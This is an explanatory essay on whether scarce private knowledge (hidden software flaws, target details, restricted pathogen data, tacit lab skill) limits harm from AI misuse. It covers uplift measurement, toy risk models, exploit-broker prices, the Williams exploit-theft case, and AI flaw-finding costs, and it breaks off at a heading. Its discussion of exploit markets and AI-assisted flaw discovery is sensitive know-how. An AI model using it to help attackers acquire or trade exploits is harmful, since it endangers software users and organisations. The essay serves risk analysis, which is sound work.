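# Does scarce private knowledge limit the harm that AI misuse can do?

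## What the claim says and what counts as private knowledge

AI misuse means the deliberate use of AI systems to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists scams and fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons among the forms of misuse. Until recently, the more technical forms were possible mostly for people with years of training. AI systems now write working code, find flaws in software and explain laboratory methods for people who have studied neither computing nor biology. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

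If lack of skill no longer holds attackers back, lack of private knowledge still may. An attacker may need to know about an unpublished flaw or how a particular company has arranged its network, and general competence alone does not supply such facts. The idea that the need for such facts will limit the harm from AI misuse appears, usually in passing, in writing on both computer security and biology.

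### Skill and ability

Security technologist Bruce Schneier's essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), written for The Guardian and posted on his blog in July, briefly describes the change behind this idea. Schneier uses "skill" to mean roughly what a person has learned to do, and "ability" to mean what the person can actually do. For most of history the two words meant the same thing. Computers separated the two, because a program lets people do things they do not understand.

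Schneier's example of the old situation is L0pht, a hacker group. In 1998 seven of its members told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. That was partly bravado, but doing anything of the kind took real skill. "Script kiddies" ran attack tools that other people had written, and as the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier thinks AI is widening the gap between attackers' skill and the attacks they can carry out much faster. He writes that most current systems can carry out cyberattacks with little prompting, though all of them still work better when a skilled attacker uses them.

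He also writes that small models that people can run on their own machines are just as good as the leading companies' models, which is probably too strong. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, estimate that models with downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind, depending on the capability. This gap hardly matters for the present question because, if the estimate holds, any general skill the leading models offer under a company's supervision will be available without that supervision within about a year.

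### The claim as a conditional

The claim is that if general skill becomes easy to obtain, inputs that are not public will limit how much harm people can do with AI.

The claim is that private knowledge becomes the bottleneck for causing harm when general skill is easy to acquire. General skill is competence that applies across targets and that a person can learn from public sources, such as programming or standard laboratory technique. Private knowledge is information that is useful for causing harm and not publicly available, such as a hidden flaw, an organisation's internal details, restricted data or know-how that only a few people have. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits the result, so that more of the other inputs helps little or not at all, as when a bakery that has run out of flour buys a second oven.

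The conditional claim can fail in several ways. General skill may remain hard to acquire for work done in a laboratory rather than on a computer. Attackers may be able to do plenty of damage with public knowledge. AI may also make some private knowledge easy to obtain, most obviously by finding hidden flaws. Or a shortage of something else may stop people first. The type of harm also matters, since scarce private knowledge could firmly limit the most destructive attacks even as ordinary ones increase greatly.

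The claim has no single founding text. For biology, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which proposes controls on access to some newly created data about pathogens. Their argument has the same conditional form as the claim. They reason that data is a good place to apply control because it remains costly and takes expertise to produce, while computing power and coding are now widely accessible. They say only that such controls "may be among the most high-leverage interventions available".

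For software, writing on the exploit trade comes closest to the claim. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, for example, attributes most of the price of a secret software attack to its inherent value and short supply, and little to labour. Schneier expects people with AI assistants to do both wonderful and horrible things, and he does not suggest that secrets will hold them back.

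### Four kinds of private knowledge

"Not public" covers very different kinds of knowledge, and how firmly each kind limits an attacker depends on how an outsider could get it. The working categories below sort private knowledge on that basis and are not taken from the literature.

#### Hidden facts about public objects

The standard example of scarce private knowledge is a flaw in widely used code. The program runs on millions of machines, and only knowledge of the flaw is scarce. A similar case would be a popular door lock that opens when someone knocks it in the right spot. An exploit is a working way to use a software flaw to attack a system. For the lock, it is the knock. A flaw is a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it or has not yet fixed it, and people also call the exploit a zero-day. After the maker announces the flaw, it becomes an N-day on every machine that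 has not been updated, just as the lock's fault remains on every door whose owner has not changed the lock.

Analysts who count zero-days use a narrower meaning. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's cases, includes a flaw only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. Such a count omits unused flaws in somebody's collection and flaws whose use nobody has detected.

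People find hidden flaws by searching. Anyone can examine the object, so a flaw is protected only by being hard to find. Someone else may find the same flaw independently, which Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) call rediscovery in *Taking Stock*. The first finder cannot prevent this and may never learn of it. Of the four kinds of private knowledge, hidden flaws look the most exposed to AI, because a machine can do the searching. AI developers seem to agree. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major threshold in its safety policy.

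Attackers still use some software flaws after they have been disclosed. A known exploited vulnerability is a disclosed flaw with evidence of use in real attacks, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the standard catalogue of them. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each entry to have a public identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on decoy machines, but scanning for the flaw or publishing code that demonstrates it does not. Anyone who uses a flaw after it is listed is using public knowledge, at least about the software, so these flaws are a natural place to look for harm that requires no private knowledge.

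#### Target-specific information

Target-specific information means facts about one organisation's systems, such as passwords, network layout or equipment settings, that nobody can work out from general knowledge. An expert on locks, for example, may not know where a particular household hides its spare key. An outsider has to steal, buy, guess or observe such facts.

Ersin Uzun, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the Rochester Institute of Technology, relies on this distinction in *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, a 2025 article in Communications of the ACM. He says attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment, require deep knowledge of the particular site, which AI tools alone may lack. This is close to the claim, but in his account the barrier depends on who the attacker is. He adds that elite criminals do obtain such information, and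 he expects more AI-driven attacks on these systems.

One kind of private knowledge can also yield another. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which intruders targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. The intruders could use this material to look for zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in the products and then attack the companies' customers.

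#### Measurements that are restricted or that nobody has made

The main example of private knowledge is functional data, which are measurements that link a biological sequence to what it does, as opposed to the sequence alone. Someone has to run experiments to get these measurements.

A single leak can permanently undo the access controls on existing data, but if nobody has made a measurement, the only direct way to get it is to run the experiment. AI models might be able to predict the result instead. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that cells and organisms are too complex and noisy for anyone to predict a pathogen's behaviour from its genome alone, which would make functional data particularly valuable for training AI models. They acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong. Several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if models can generalise far enough from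 plentiful data, the scarcity of other data will limit misuse much less.

Developers sometimes try to create this kind of scarcity inside a model through data filtering, which means removing chosen material from its training data so that it does not learn a capability. Filtering does not make the material private, though, because anyone can still read whatever remains public.

#### Know-how held by people

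Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since nobody learns it from a description. An outsider can get tacit knowledge by practising or by recruiting someone who already has it.

Tacit knowledge is private only when few people have it. If a handful of people in the world can make a process work, their know-how is effectively private, even if they have published everything they could write down. A skill shared by tens of thousands of laboratory technicians is not private, because a newcomer can learn it through months of laboratory practice. Anyone who counts every missing skill as private knowledge can explain any failed attack after the fact, which makes the claim almost impossible to test.

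### How researchers describe and measure the danger

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, with what resources, and what obstacles they face. A shopkeeper makes one when he decides to guard against shoplifters rather than safe-crackers because his safe is empty. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to list the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, then identify the steps that most obstruct an attacker (the bottlenecks), because AI help matters most there. Private knowledge fits easily into such a list, but a company could list tools, skills and resources without considering it.

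Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using AI, compared with the tools they already had. The comparison is the important part. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio for it,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

where the people without AI still have search engines and other ordinary resources. Tax returns make a harmless example. If a bookkeeper finishes two a day with the official guidance and six with an AI system, *U* is 3. When people can do nothing at all without AI and something with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for the closest scrutiny.

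People use the word "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts RAND researchers, who count any gain in human performance from access to AI, with the UK's AI institute, which uses the word in connection with bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no human in the comparison.

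An uplift trial compares people working with AI to similar people working without it. For example, a researcher could give forty home cooks the same unfamiliar recipe and let a randomly chosen half consult a chatbot. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition where the AI system does the task alone, to show whether the people contribute anything or just pass on its output.

If a task depends on a secret that neither group has and AI cannot supply, both groups score zero and the ratio *U* is undefined. The result would not show how much AI might help someone who has the secret.

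### Other things that could limit harm

Shortages other than private knowledge could also be the bottleneck. In biology, the leading candidates are tacit skill and materials. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the evidence and conclude that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks, while tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers in the laboratory. They note that other researchers consider the tacit barrier overstated. They also stress the importance of access to equipment and supplies, and treat commercial DNA synthesis as a control point because a digital design has to be made into a physical molecule before it can have any effect.

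Money matters too. In the Communications of the ACM article, the owner of a software firm points out that more advanced AI set-ups need much more expensive computing, though prices change quickly and the remark may be out of date. Money also overlaps with private knowledge, as materials mostly do not, because a rich attacker can buy some secrets. According to Charrier and colleagues, only the best-resourced groups used to have zero-day exploits, but commercial surveillance vendors now supply them to a wider range of customers than ever before.

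Schneier cares most about intent as a limit on harm. He observes that many doctors and engineers already know how to do terrible things but hardly any of them do, because the long training that gave them the skill also gave them a professional ethic. If he is right, much dangerous knowledge was never private. Whole professions had it, and it was rarely misused because of the character of the people willing to spend years acquiring it. Making such skill easy for anyone to get would then remove a safeguard that doesn't depend on secrecy.

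Finally, how fast defenders patch bears directly on the claim, because an N-day is useful only while somebody has failed to patch it. An attacker can get by on public knowledge if owners take months to patch, but public flaws are of little use against owners who patch within hours, so the attacker then needs a zero-day or inside information. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in a 2026 statement quoted by Schneier that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". Their advice was mostly the standard advice, with more urgency.

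## When a scarce input limits harm: the argument in theory

The claim that private knowledge will limit the harm from AI misuse rests on four premises:

1. Serious harm needs several inputs, and private knowledge is one of them.
2. AI makes general skill cheap.
3. Private knowledge stays scarce even when attackers have AI.
4. AI cannot replace private knowledge, either by supplying a substitute or by opening a route that avoids it.

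The premise about skill looks sound for software because AI can now exploit flaws as well as find them, as *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* stresses. The other premises have weaknesses that vary with the kind of private knowledge.

Hidden flaws may not stay scarce. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) points out that organisations have managed software flaws on the assumption that people find only a fraction of them, which may no longer hold with advanced AI. Developers also introduce new flaws as they change their programs. Turning a suspected flaw into a usable attack still takes much more work, as Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) emphasise in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. An input that crashes a program may give an attacker nothing useful, and an exploit that works in a test may fail against a well-defended system. But much of this work requires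 general skill, which AI is supposed to be making easier to obtain.

For target-specific information, by contrast, the premise that AI cannot replace private knowledge seems fairly safe, because AI cannot deduce a password that someone chose at random. But attackers can still get people to reveal such information. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, modelled phishing emails that AI tailors to each recipient using public, leaked or stolen data. They assumed that 3 percent of people click on an ordinary phishing email and 30 percent on a carefully tailored one. In the model, tailoring raised the chance of an unnoticed break-in from 28 to 84 percent. The chance fell back to 28 percent when automatic detection caught 25 percent of messages instead of 1 percent.

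For restricted functional data the weak point is replacement, since AI models may learn to predict the measurements.

Tacit knowledge may undermine the premise that skill is easy to obtain. A shortage of ordinary laboratory skill, rather than of secrets, would then limit harm. If AI coaching and laboratory robots do supply that skill, the premise about replacement fails instead. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, think physical and tacit barriers still hold but are eroding. They call the reassurance these barriers offer "a monitored, time-limited assumption".

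### One example, three models

Even if all four premises are true, they do not say how the inputs combine. An invented example shows how much depends on this.

Let *s* be an attacker's general skill and *k* the attacker's private knowledge, each between 0 and 1. Suppose *k* is 0.05 and AI raises *s* from 0.10 to 0.90.

If the scarcer input sets the result, success is min(*s*, *k*), the smaller of the two numbers, and raising the larger one doesn't help. If the attacker must complete two separate steps, one needing skill and the other private knowledge, success is *s* × *k*. If either input is enough by itself, the attacker fails only when both fail, so success is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *k*).

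| How the inputs combine | *k* = 0.05, *s* = 0.10 | *k* = 0.05, *s* = 0.90 | *k* = 0.5, *s* = 0.10 | *k* = 0.5, *s* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcer input sets the result: min(*s*, *k*) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both steps must succeed: *s* × *k* | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Either suffices: 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *k*) | 0.145 | 0.905 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The strong form of the claim is that more skill adds no harm while private knowledge stays scarce. Only the min model gives that result. When both steps must succeed, the same rise in skill makes success nine times as likely whether *k* is 0.05 or 0.5, because *k* cancels out of the ratio. The probability of success rises by 0.04 when private knowledge is scarce and by 0.40 when it is not. In this model, scarce private knowledge therefore lowers the risk but does not stop added skill from increasing it.

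A weaker form of the claim still holds when the inputs are multiplied. The product can never exceed *k*, so no amount of skill can raise success above 0.05 until the attacker gets more private knowledge. When either input is enough on its own, there is no such ceiling, and scarce private knowledge hardly matters once skill is high.

The table also shows the effect of a leak that raises *k* from 0.05 to 0.5. If both steps must succeed, the leak adds 0.045 to the chance of success when *s* is 0.10 and 0.405 when *s* is 0.90. So if AI does make skill easy to acquire, protecting secrets of this sort becomes more important. The reverse holds when either input suffices, because the leak then adds 0.405 before AI and only 0.045 after it.

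Whether min or multiplication fits better depends partly on who holds the secrets. Suppose that of 1,000 would-be attackers, 50 have the private knowledge and 100 have the skill. If all 50 are among the skilled 100, then 50 people can carry out the attack, and giving AI to everyone else doesn't change that number, as in the min model. If skill and private knowledge are unrelated, as in the multiplication model, only about 5 people have both, and if AI raises the number of skilled people to 900, about 45 do. The extra 40 already had the private knowledge but lacked the skill, such as a resentful employee who knows the company's network but cannot program. The strong claim is therefore more plausible for secrets that only intelligence services hold than for secrets that ordinary staff hold.

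*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models the multiplying case, in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the result. In that model, output rises steeply with workers' skill. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb) extends this to machines. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. If the same is true of attackers, AI that writes their code gives them more time to get hold of the secret, and *k* does not stay at 0.05.

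In their risk models, Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage when an attack must pass through every stage, and use the either-suffices formula where a stage has alternative routes. Getting into a network is one such stage, because an attacker may use a software flaw or trick an employee. They warn that assigning one small probability to a stage with several routes understates the risk. The alternatives seem to matter in practice. In incident figures from the telecoms company Verizon, cited by Pesoli and colleagues, attackers got in through software flaws in 20 percent of breaches, stolen or abused credentials in 22 percent and phishing in 16 percent.

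### What the example leaves out

The example follows one attacker making one attempt. Total harm also depends on how many people try, how often they try and how much damage each success does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated all of these for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In seven of the nine, the best AI of the time raised the estimated risk. The number of attackers, number of attempts, chance of success and damage all contributed to the increase, and none contributed the most in every scenario. Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, and language models simulated experts for the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

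Repeated attempts can make up for a low chance of success. With a 0.05 chance per attempt, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 0.64. This holds even in the min model, provided the attempts are independent. They are not independent if they all target the same organisation and the same missing password stops every one. They are much closer to independent if each targets a different organisation, since one of the twenty may have left its password somewhere public.

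Attackers can also choose their targets. If *k* is 0.05 for nine organisations and 0.5 for a tenth, an attacker who only wants money will attack the tenth, so the average is of little use. Lohn and Jackson expect automated phishing to change little for organisations that attackers already target often. They are more worried about organisations that used to be too obscure to be worth a carefully written email. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise concentrates on "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt better defences. Someone who wants to damage one particular power station can't switch to an easier target, so the claim should hold better for attacks on a chosen target than for crime in general.

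This affects where the extra harm comes from. In an illustrative calculation by Anterola and colleagues, about 73 percent of the cyber harm that AI adds comes from phishing, email fraud and off-the-shelf malware, which need little private knowledge. They say this split follows from how they set up the model and is not an independent finding.

The omission that most weakens the claim is that AI may produce the private input itself. The example holds *k* fixed while *s* rises. If the AI system that writes the attacker's code also finds the hidden flaw, both rise, and all three models predict a large increase.

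The argument also leaves out defenders, who have AI too. Anterola and colleagues omit defensive AI from their estimate and call the result an upper bound for that reason. Knowledge of a flaw is as useful to the person who fixes it as to the person who exploits it, so keeping it secret protects people only if attackers would gain more from it than defenders would.

### When spreading knowledge helps attackers

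The general problem is usually called an information hazard, a name given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, a burglar could learn when a family will be away.

Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details such as the blueprint of a weapon, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea without the details. Keeping details secret protects people only if those who have the idea can't work out the rest, and Bostrom thinks that a "suitably prepared developer" sometimes can. AI could make many more people suitably prepared. If so, people could use general skill to work out private knowledge, and the example's assumption that *s* and *k* are separate would be wrong.

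An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which public knowledge is dangerous. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and public discussion can shorten that search. Dangerous knowledge can therefore be public but still hard to pick out, which blurs the line between public and private. AI that searches the literature well might shorten the search too. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it by signalling that it is valuable.

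Bostrom catalogues these harms but says he does not try to establish how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of information. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, weigh harms from misuse against those benefits. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and people arguing about that decision often borrowed ideas from computer security.

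In the paper's account, how much a publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or sharing it among themselves. It also depends on whether they could understand and apply the knowledge, and how much else they would need. The paper's term for a publication that contains everything an attacker needs is "sufficient". Defenders might also have had the knowledge already. If they did not, the benefit to them depends on whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to spread.

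Publication therefore helps some attackers much more than others. The least capable cannot use the published knowledge, and the most capable would have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range of capability between them the "Goldilocks zone".

AI plausibly lowers both ends of this zone, though they wrote too early to discuss that. The lower end drops as AI helps weaker attackers apply what they read, so secrecy protects against more people. The upper end drops as AI helps attackers discover things for themselves, which leaves fewer people whom secrecy can stop. The claim about private knowledge assumes that AI helps attackers apply knowledge much more than it helps them discover it. That seems reasonable for passwords and for measurements nobody has made, but much less so for software flaws.

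Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Other people are likely to find the same flaw anyway, patches take only weeks to write, and they spread easily over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could derive its master key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, since knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone build a better shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively place much AI research closer to locks and nuclear engineering than to software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

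*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies this framework to AI models that anyone can download. It treats the tilt towards attackers as tentative, because so many factors affect the balance that outcomes are hard to predict. A more basic problem is that the framework assumes somebody decides whether to disclose. Nobody can make that decision if an AI system will find a flaw for anyone who runs it.

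They also seem too optimistic about software patches. In the data that Lohn and Jackson use, about 80 percent of flaws have a patch on the day of disclosure, but after a hundred days owners have patched only about half of all machines against half of all flaws.

### Whether the supply of hidden flaws runs out

For hidden flaws, the premise of continuing scarcity depends on how many there are to find. In the model that Lohn and Jackson use, a tester finds flaws quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate of

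$$r(t) = a\,t^{-b}$$

where *t* is time spent searching, *a* sets the initial rate and *b* sets how fast the finds dry up. For basic fuzzing, an automated method that feeds a program huge numbers of inputs to see which ones crash it, they take *b* to be 3. For groups of human testers who pool their results, *b* is about 0.4.

The total the tester finds levels off only if *b* is greater than 1. Suppose we count from *t* = 1. If *b* is 3, then by *t* = 10 the tester has found 99 percent of everything it will ever find. If *b* is 0.4, the total at *t* = 100 is about five times the total at *t* = 10.

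Lohn and Jackson conclude that a tool that only searches faster should help defenders, who can find most of the flaws it can detect before they release the program. A more creative tool, one that keeps finding new flaws as people do, may do more harm than good by supplying attackers long after release. Hidden flaws become scarcer over time with the first kind of tool, which fits the claim that scarce private knowledge limits harm, but they don't run out with the second.

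In 2022 they wrote that machines were still no match for people at this. In 2026, according to Pesoli and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found long-standing flaws in mature, widely used programs. This suggests that current AI is closer to the human pattern than to that of fuzzing, although we can't infer *b* from a list of the flaws it found.

An endless supply need not favour attackers, because defenders can search too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model what happens when both sides search harder. The attacker gains at low levels of effort by finding gaps the defender hasn't covered, but at high levels the defender covers nearly everything. They compare this to a border wall, where half a wall gives much less than half the protection because the attacker walks round it.

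That is the best theoretical reason to expect AI to make hidden flaws scarce again in the long run. It requires defenders to search code faster than new code appears, and to fix the flaws they find. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a growing population of attackers around each unpatched flaw. In that model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and effective patching.

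Lohn and Jackson's estimates support the same conclusion, though they consider their models highly uncertain and useful mainly for making assumptions explicit. Writing patches instantly would reduce the peak share of exposed computers by only about 13 percent, while installing them five times faster would reduce it by about 25 percent. If AI could write both exploits and patches instantly, 30 percent more systems would be exposed after a hundred days than without it, because owners would still be slow to install the patches. An attacker in this scenario doesn't need private knowledge, since the flaw is already public.

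## What exploit prices show about the value of secrecy

For hidden software flaws, the claim that scarce private knowledge limits AI misuse depends on whether that knowledge stays scarce once AI can do much of the skilled work. Governments and criminals buy and sell knowledge of these flaws, so prices are some evidence of how scarce it is. The evidence is poor because most deals are confidential and most of the well-known prices come from advertisements.

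### How the trade works

The trade has three main parties, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. A researcher finds a flaw, a broker buys the exploit and turns it into a finished product, and an intelligence or military agency buys the product. Criminals also trade exploits among themselves on underground forums. Agencies want the flaw only for the period of covert access it gives them.

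Buyers care so much about exclusivity because a second attacker using the same flaw gives defenders another chance to notice it, and once the maker learns of it, a patch can end everyone's access. d'Antoine, who runs the offensive security company Margin Research, writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) that a zero-day has had value because people assume that only the supplier and the customer know about it.

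Secret exploits are hard to sell. Customers generally can't inspect an exploit before paying, presumably because a buyer who had seen the flaw would no longer need the seller. The exploit may also become worthless while the two sides negotiate. An analysis of leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, found a high level of distrust between buyers and sellers (described in Loeb 2016).

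Contract terms can reduce the buyer's risk in an exploit sale. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents helped to compile, is the fullest collection of these terms. It gets at least one important date wrong, so its figures are better treated as leads than as settled facts. In one leaked deal, Hacking Team bought a non-exclusive Adobe Flash exploit for $45,000, paying half up front and the rest in two monthly instalments. This arrangement would protect a buyer if a patch arrived early. In another deal, Hacking Team paid $80,500 for exclusive rights to an Adobe Reader exploit, but the products differ, so the two prices don't show how much exclusivity adds.

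In a 2024 forum advert, a seller asked 0.5 bitcoin for a copy of a firewall exploit and 1 bitcoin for exclusive rights. Selling exclusively means giving up all later sales, so the doubled price suggests that this seller expected to find only about two buyers.

Adverts also show how much value an exploit loses when its flaw becomes public. Virus Bulletin's *Dark deals*, a 2024 conference presentation, compares asking prices for exploits that give an intruder fuller control of a computer they have already entered. Sellers asked $60,000 to $250,000 if the flaw was secret and $500 to $10,000 if it was public. The cheapest exploit for a secret flaw was priced at six times the most expensive one for a public flaw. Both kinds of exploit require someone who can write working code for them, but the secret kind also requires someone to find the flaw.

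### Advertised prices and actual sales

Brokers publish the most they might pay for an ideal exploit. They offer the most for a full chain, a set of exploits that together take over a device, and especially for a "zero-click" chain, which works without the victim doing anything. The table separates these offers from reported payments, using figures from the same compilation.

| Year | Target | Amount | Evidence |
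|---|---|---|---|
| **Advertised offers** | | | |
| 2015 | iPhone, full chain | $500,000 | Zerodium price list |
| 2016 | iPhone, full chain | $1.5 million | Zerodium price list |
| 2019 | Android, zero-click chain | $2.5 million | Zerodium price list |
| 2023 | iPhone or Android, zero-click chain | $20 million | Operation Zero announcement |
| 2024 | iPhone | $5–7 million | Crowdfense price list |
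| 2024 | Phone, zero-click chain by text message | $9 million | Crowdfense price list |
| 2025 | iPhone and Android, full chain | $2.5 million | Operation Zero's revised offer |
| **Reported payments** | | | |
| 2007 | Linux | $50,000 | Seller's own account |
| 2014 | Windows, exclusive | $95,000 | Leaked emails |
| 2016 | One iPhone model, to get past its passcode | $900,000 | Press report of an FBI purchase |
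| 2022–25 | Eight stolen tools | $1.3 million in total | US criminal case |

Only the last of these payments comes from a court case. Governments have confirmed some larger sums, but mostly for complete surveillance products. Mexico, for example, disclosed spending $61 million on 31 contracts for Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. That money paid for software and service as well as access to secret flaws, so nobody can work out the price of a single flaw from the total.

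Advertised offers for iPhone exploits rose 10- to 14-fold between 2015 and 2024, or roughly 30 percent a year. But the figures come from different brokers, and phones became much harder to attack over the same period. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, cut its offer from $20 million to $2.5 million within two years. SecurityWeek reported that Zerodium, which published the best-known price list, appears to have closed in 2025.

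It is unclear whether sellers usually get more or less than the published prices. The compilation cites an academic estimate that deals close at 30 to 70 percent of the advertised maximum. But one research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times Zerodium's list prices, in a passage quoted in blkstone's *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017). According to the same passage, the buyer often sets the price, regardless of how long the work took.

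### The Williams case

The best-documented recent sale involves Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds zero-days and builds exploits for Five Eyes intelligence agencies. Williams admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2026 press release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Uren (2025) reports in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that the broker, Operation Zero, claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

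Williams signed contracts for an initial payment and further payments for support. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer* puts their total value at around $4 million, or about $500,000 per tool. The compilation lists $1.3 million as the amount he actually received, or about $160,000 per tool. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. A later judgment added $10 million in restitution to his former employer and its parent company. The US government also sanctioned the broker.

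The compilation contrasts the $160,000 average with Operation Zero's $20 million offer and calls the gap the most important fact in current pricing. This comparison is misleading. The $20 million was for a complete zero-click attack on a phone, while Williams sold components. His lawyer told the court that Williams had picked the products he thought least likely to cause harm. Williams also couldn't offer exclusivity, because Trenchant still had everything he sold, and as a thief he was in a weak position to bargain.

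The employer's loss is better evidence of the value of secrecy than the sale price is. Williams took copies, so Trenchant kept its code and engineers, and its main loss was control over who else had the tools. The $10 million in restitution comes to $1.25 million per tool, nearly eight times what Williams apparently received. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on his own estimate of what just two of the tools were worth. The court documents on damages are sealed, and the $10 million may cover other costs, so it is only a rough guide to what exclusivity was worth.

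The case also shows how easily a company can lose a secret that was expensive to create. Trenchant put Williams in charge of its investigation into the leak, and he went on stealing. Zetter has also reported that Williams kept selling after learning that a different broker, in South Korea, was using code he had sold.

### How long secrets have lasted

An exclusive secret is worth more if it is likely to last. Ablon and Bogart's study for RAND found that flaws in one private collection stayed undisclosed for 6.9 years on average, and that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of them per year. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that the collection had more than 200 flaws, and that a quarter of them lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5. Writing an exploit took about 22 days, far less time than a typical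 flaw stayed secret.

Herr, Schneier and Morris reached a much higher figure in the same year. They studied more than 4,300 reported flaws in widely used software and estimated that someone else finds 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year. If the rates stay constant, outsiders will find about a quarter of a collection of flaws within five years at RAND's rate, and between 56 and 67 percent at the higher rates.

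Part of the gap probably comes from which flaws each team could study. The flaws RAND studied came from a group that had chosen to keep them, so they may have been unusually hard to find. Flaws that researchers report to software makers are likely to include more that are easy to find. Herr and Ablon (2017) point out in their joint presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that the length of the period studied also matters a lot.

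Some people in the trade doubted the RAND figures from the start. The head of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days, told Motherboard (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*) that in his experience they lasted nearer one year on average and about three at most. He had a commercial reason to say so, since customers whose exploits expire quickly have to buy more.

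Governments need these numbers when they decide whether to keep a flaw secret or report it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that a US government review acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose flaws if rediscovery is rare and flaws live long. But the government did disclose 39 in 2023, Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

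Both rediscovery estimates cover a period when people did most of the difficult searching. No comparable estimate seems to exist for 2026, and the newer evidence is mostly about cost. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tested seven publicly available AI models on a serious flaw in Chrome's V8 component that was not in their training data. Eight months earlier, the best model had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. A newer model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

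Xint sells AI flaw-finding and may have picked a flaw that shows a large improvement, and one flaw can't give a rediscovery rate. Still, if anyone with a few dollars can find a flaw, its owner can hardly count on keeping it secret for 6.9 years. A new version of the RAND study would need to take a collection of flaws that are still secret and measure how many of them current models find.

### The dispute over half-days

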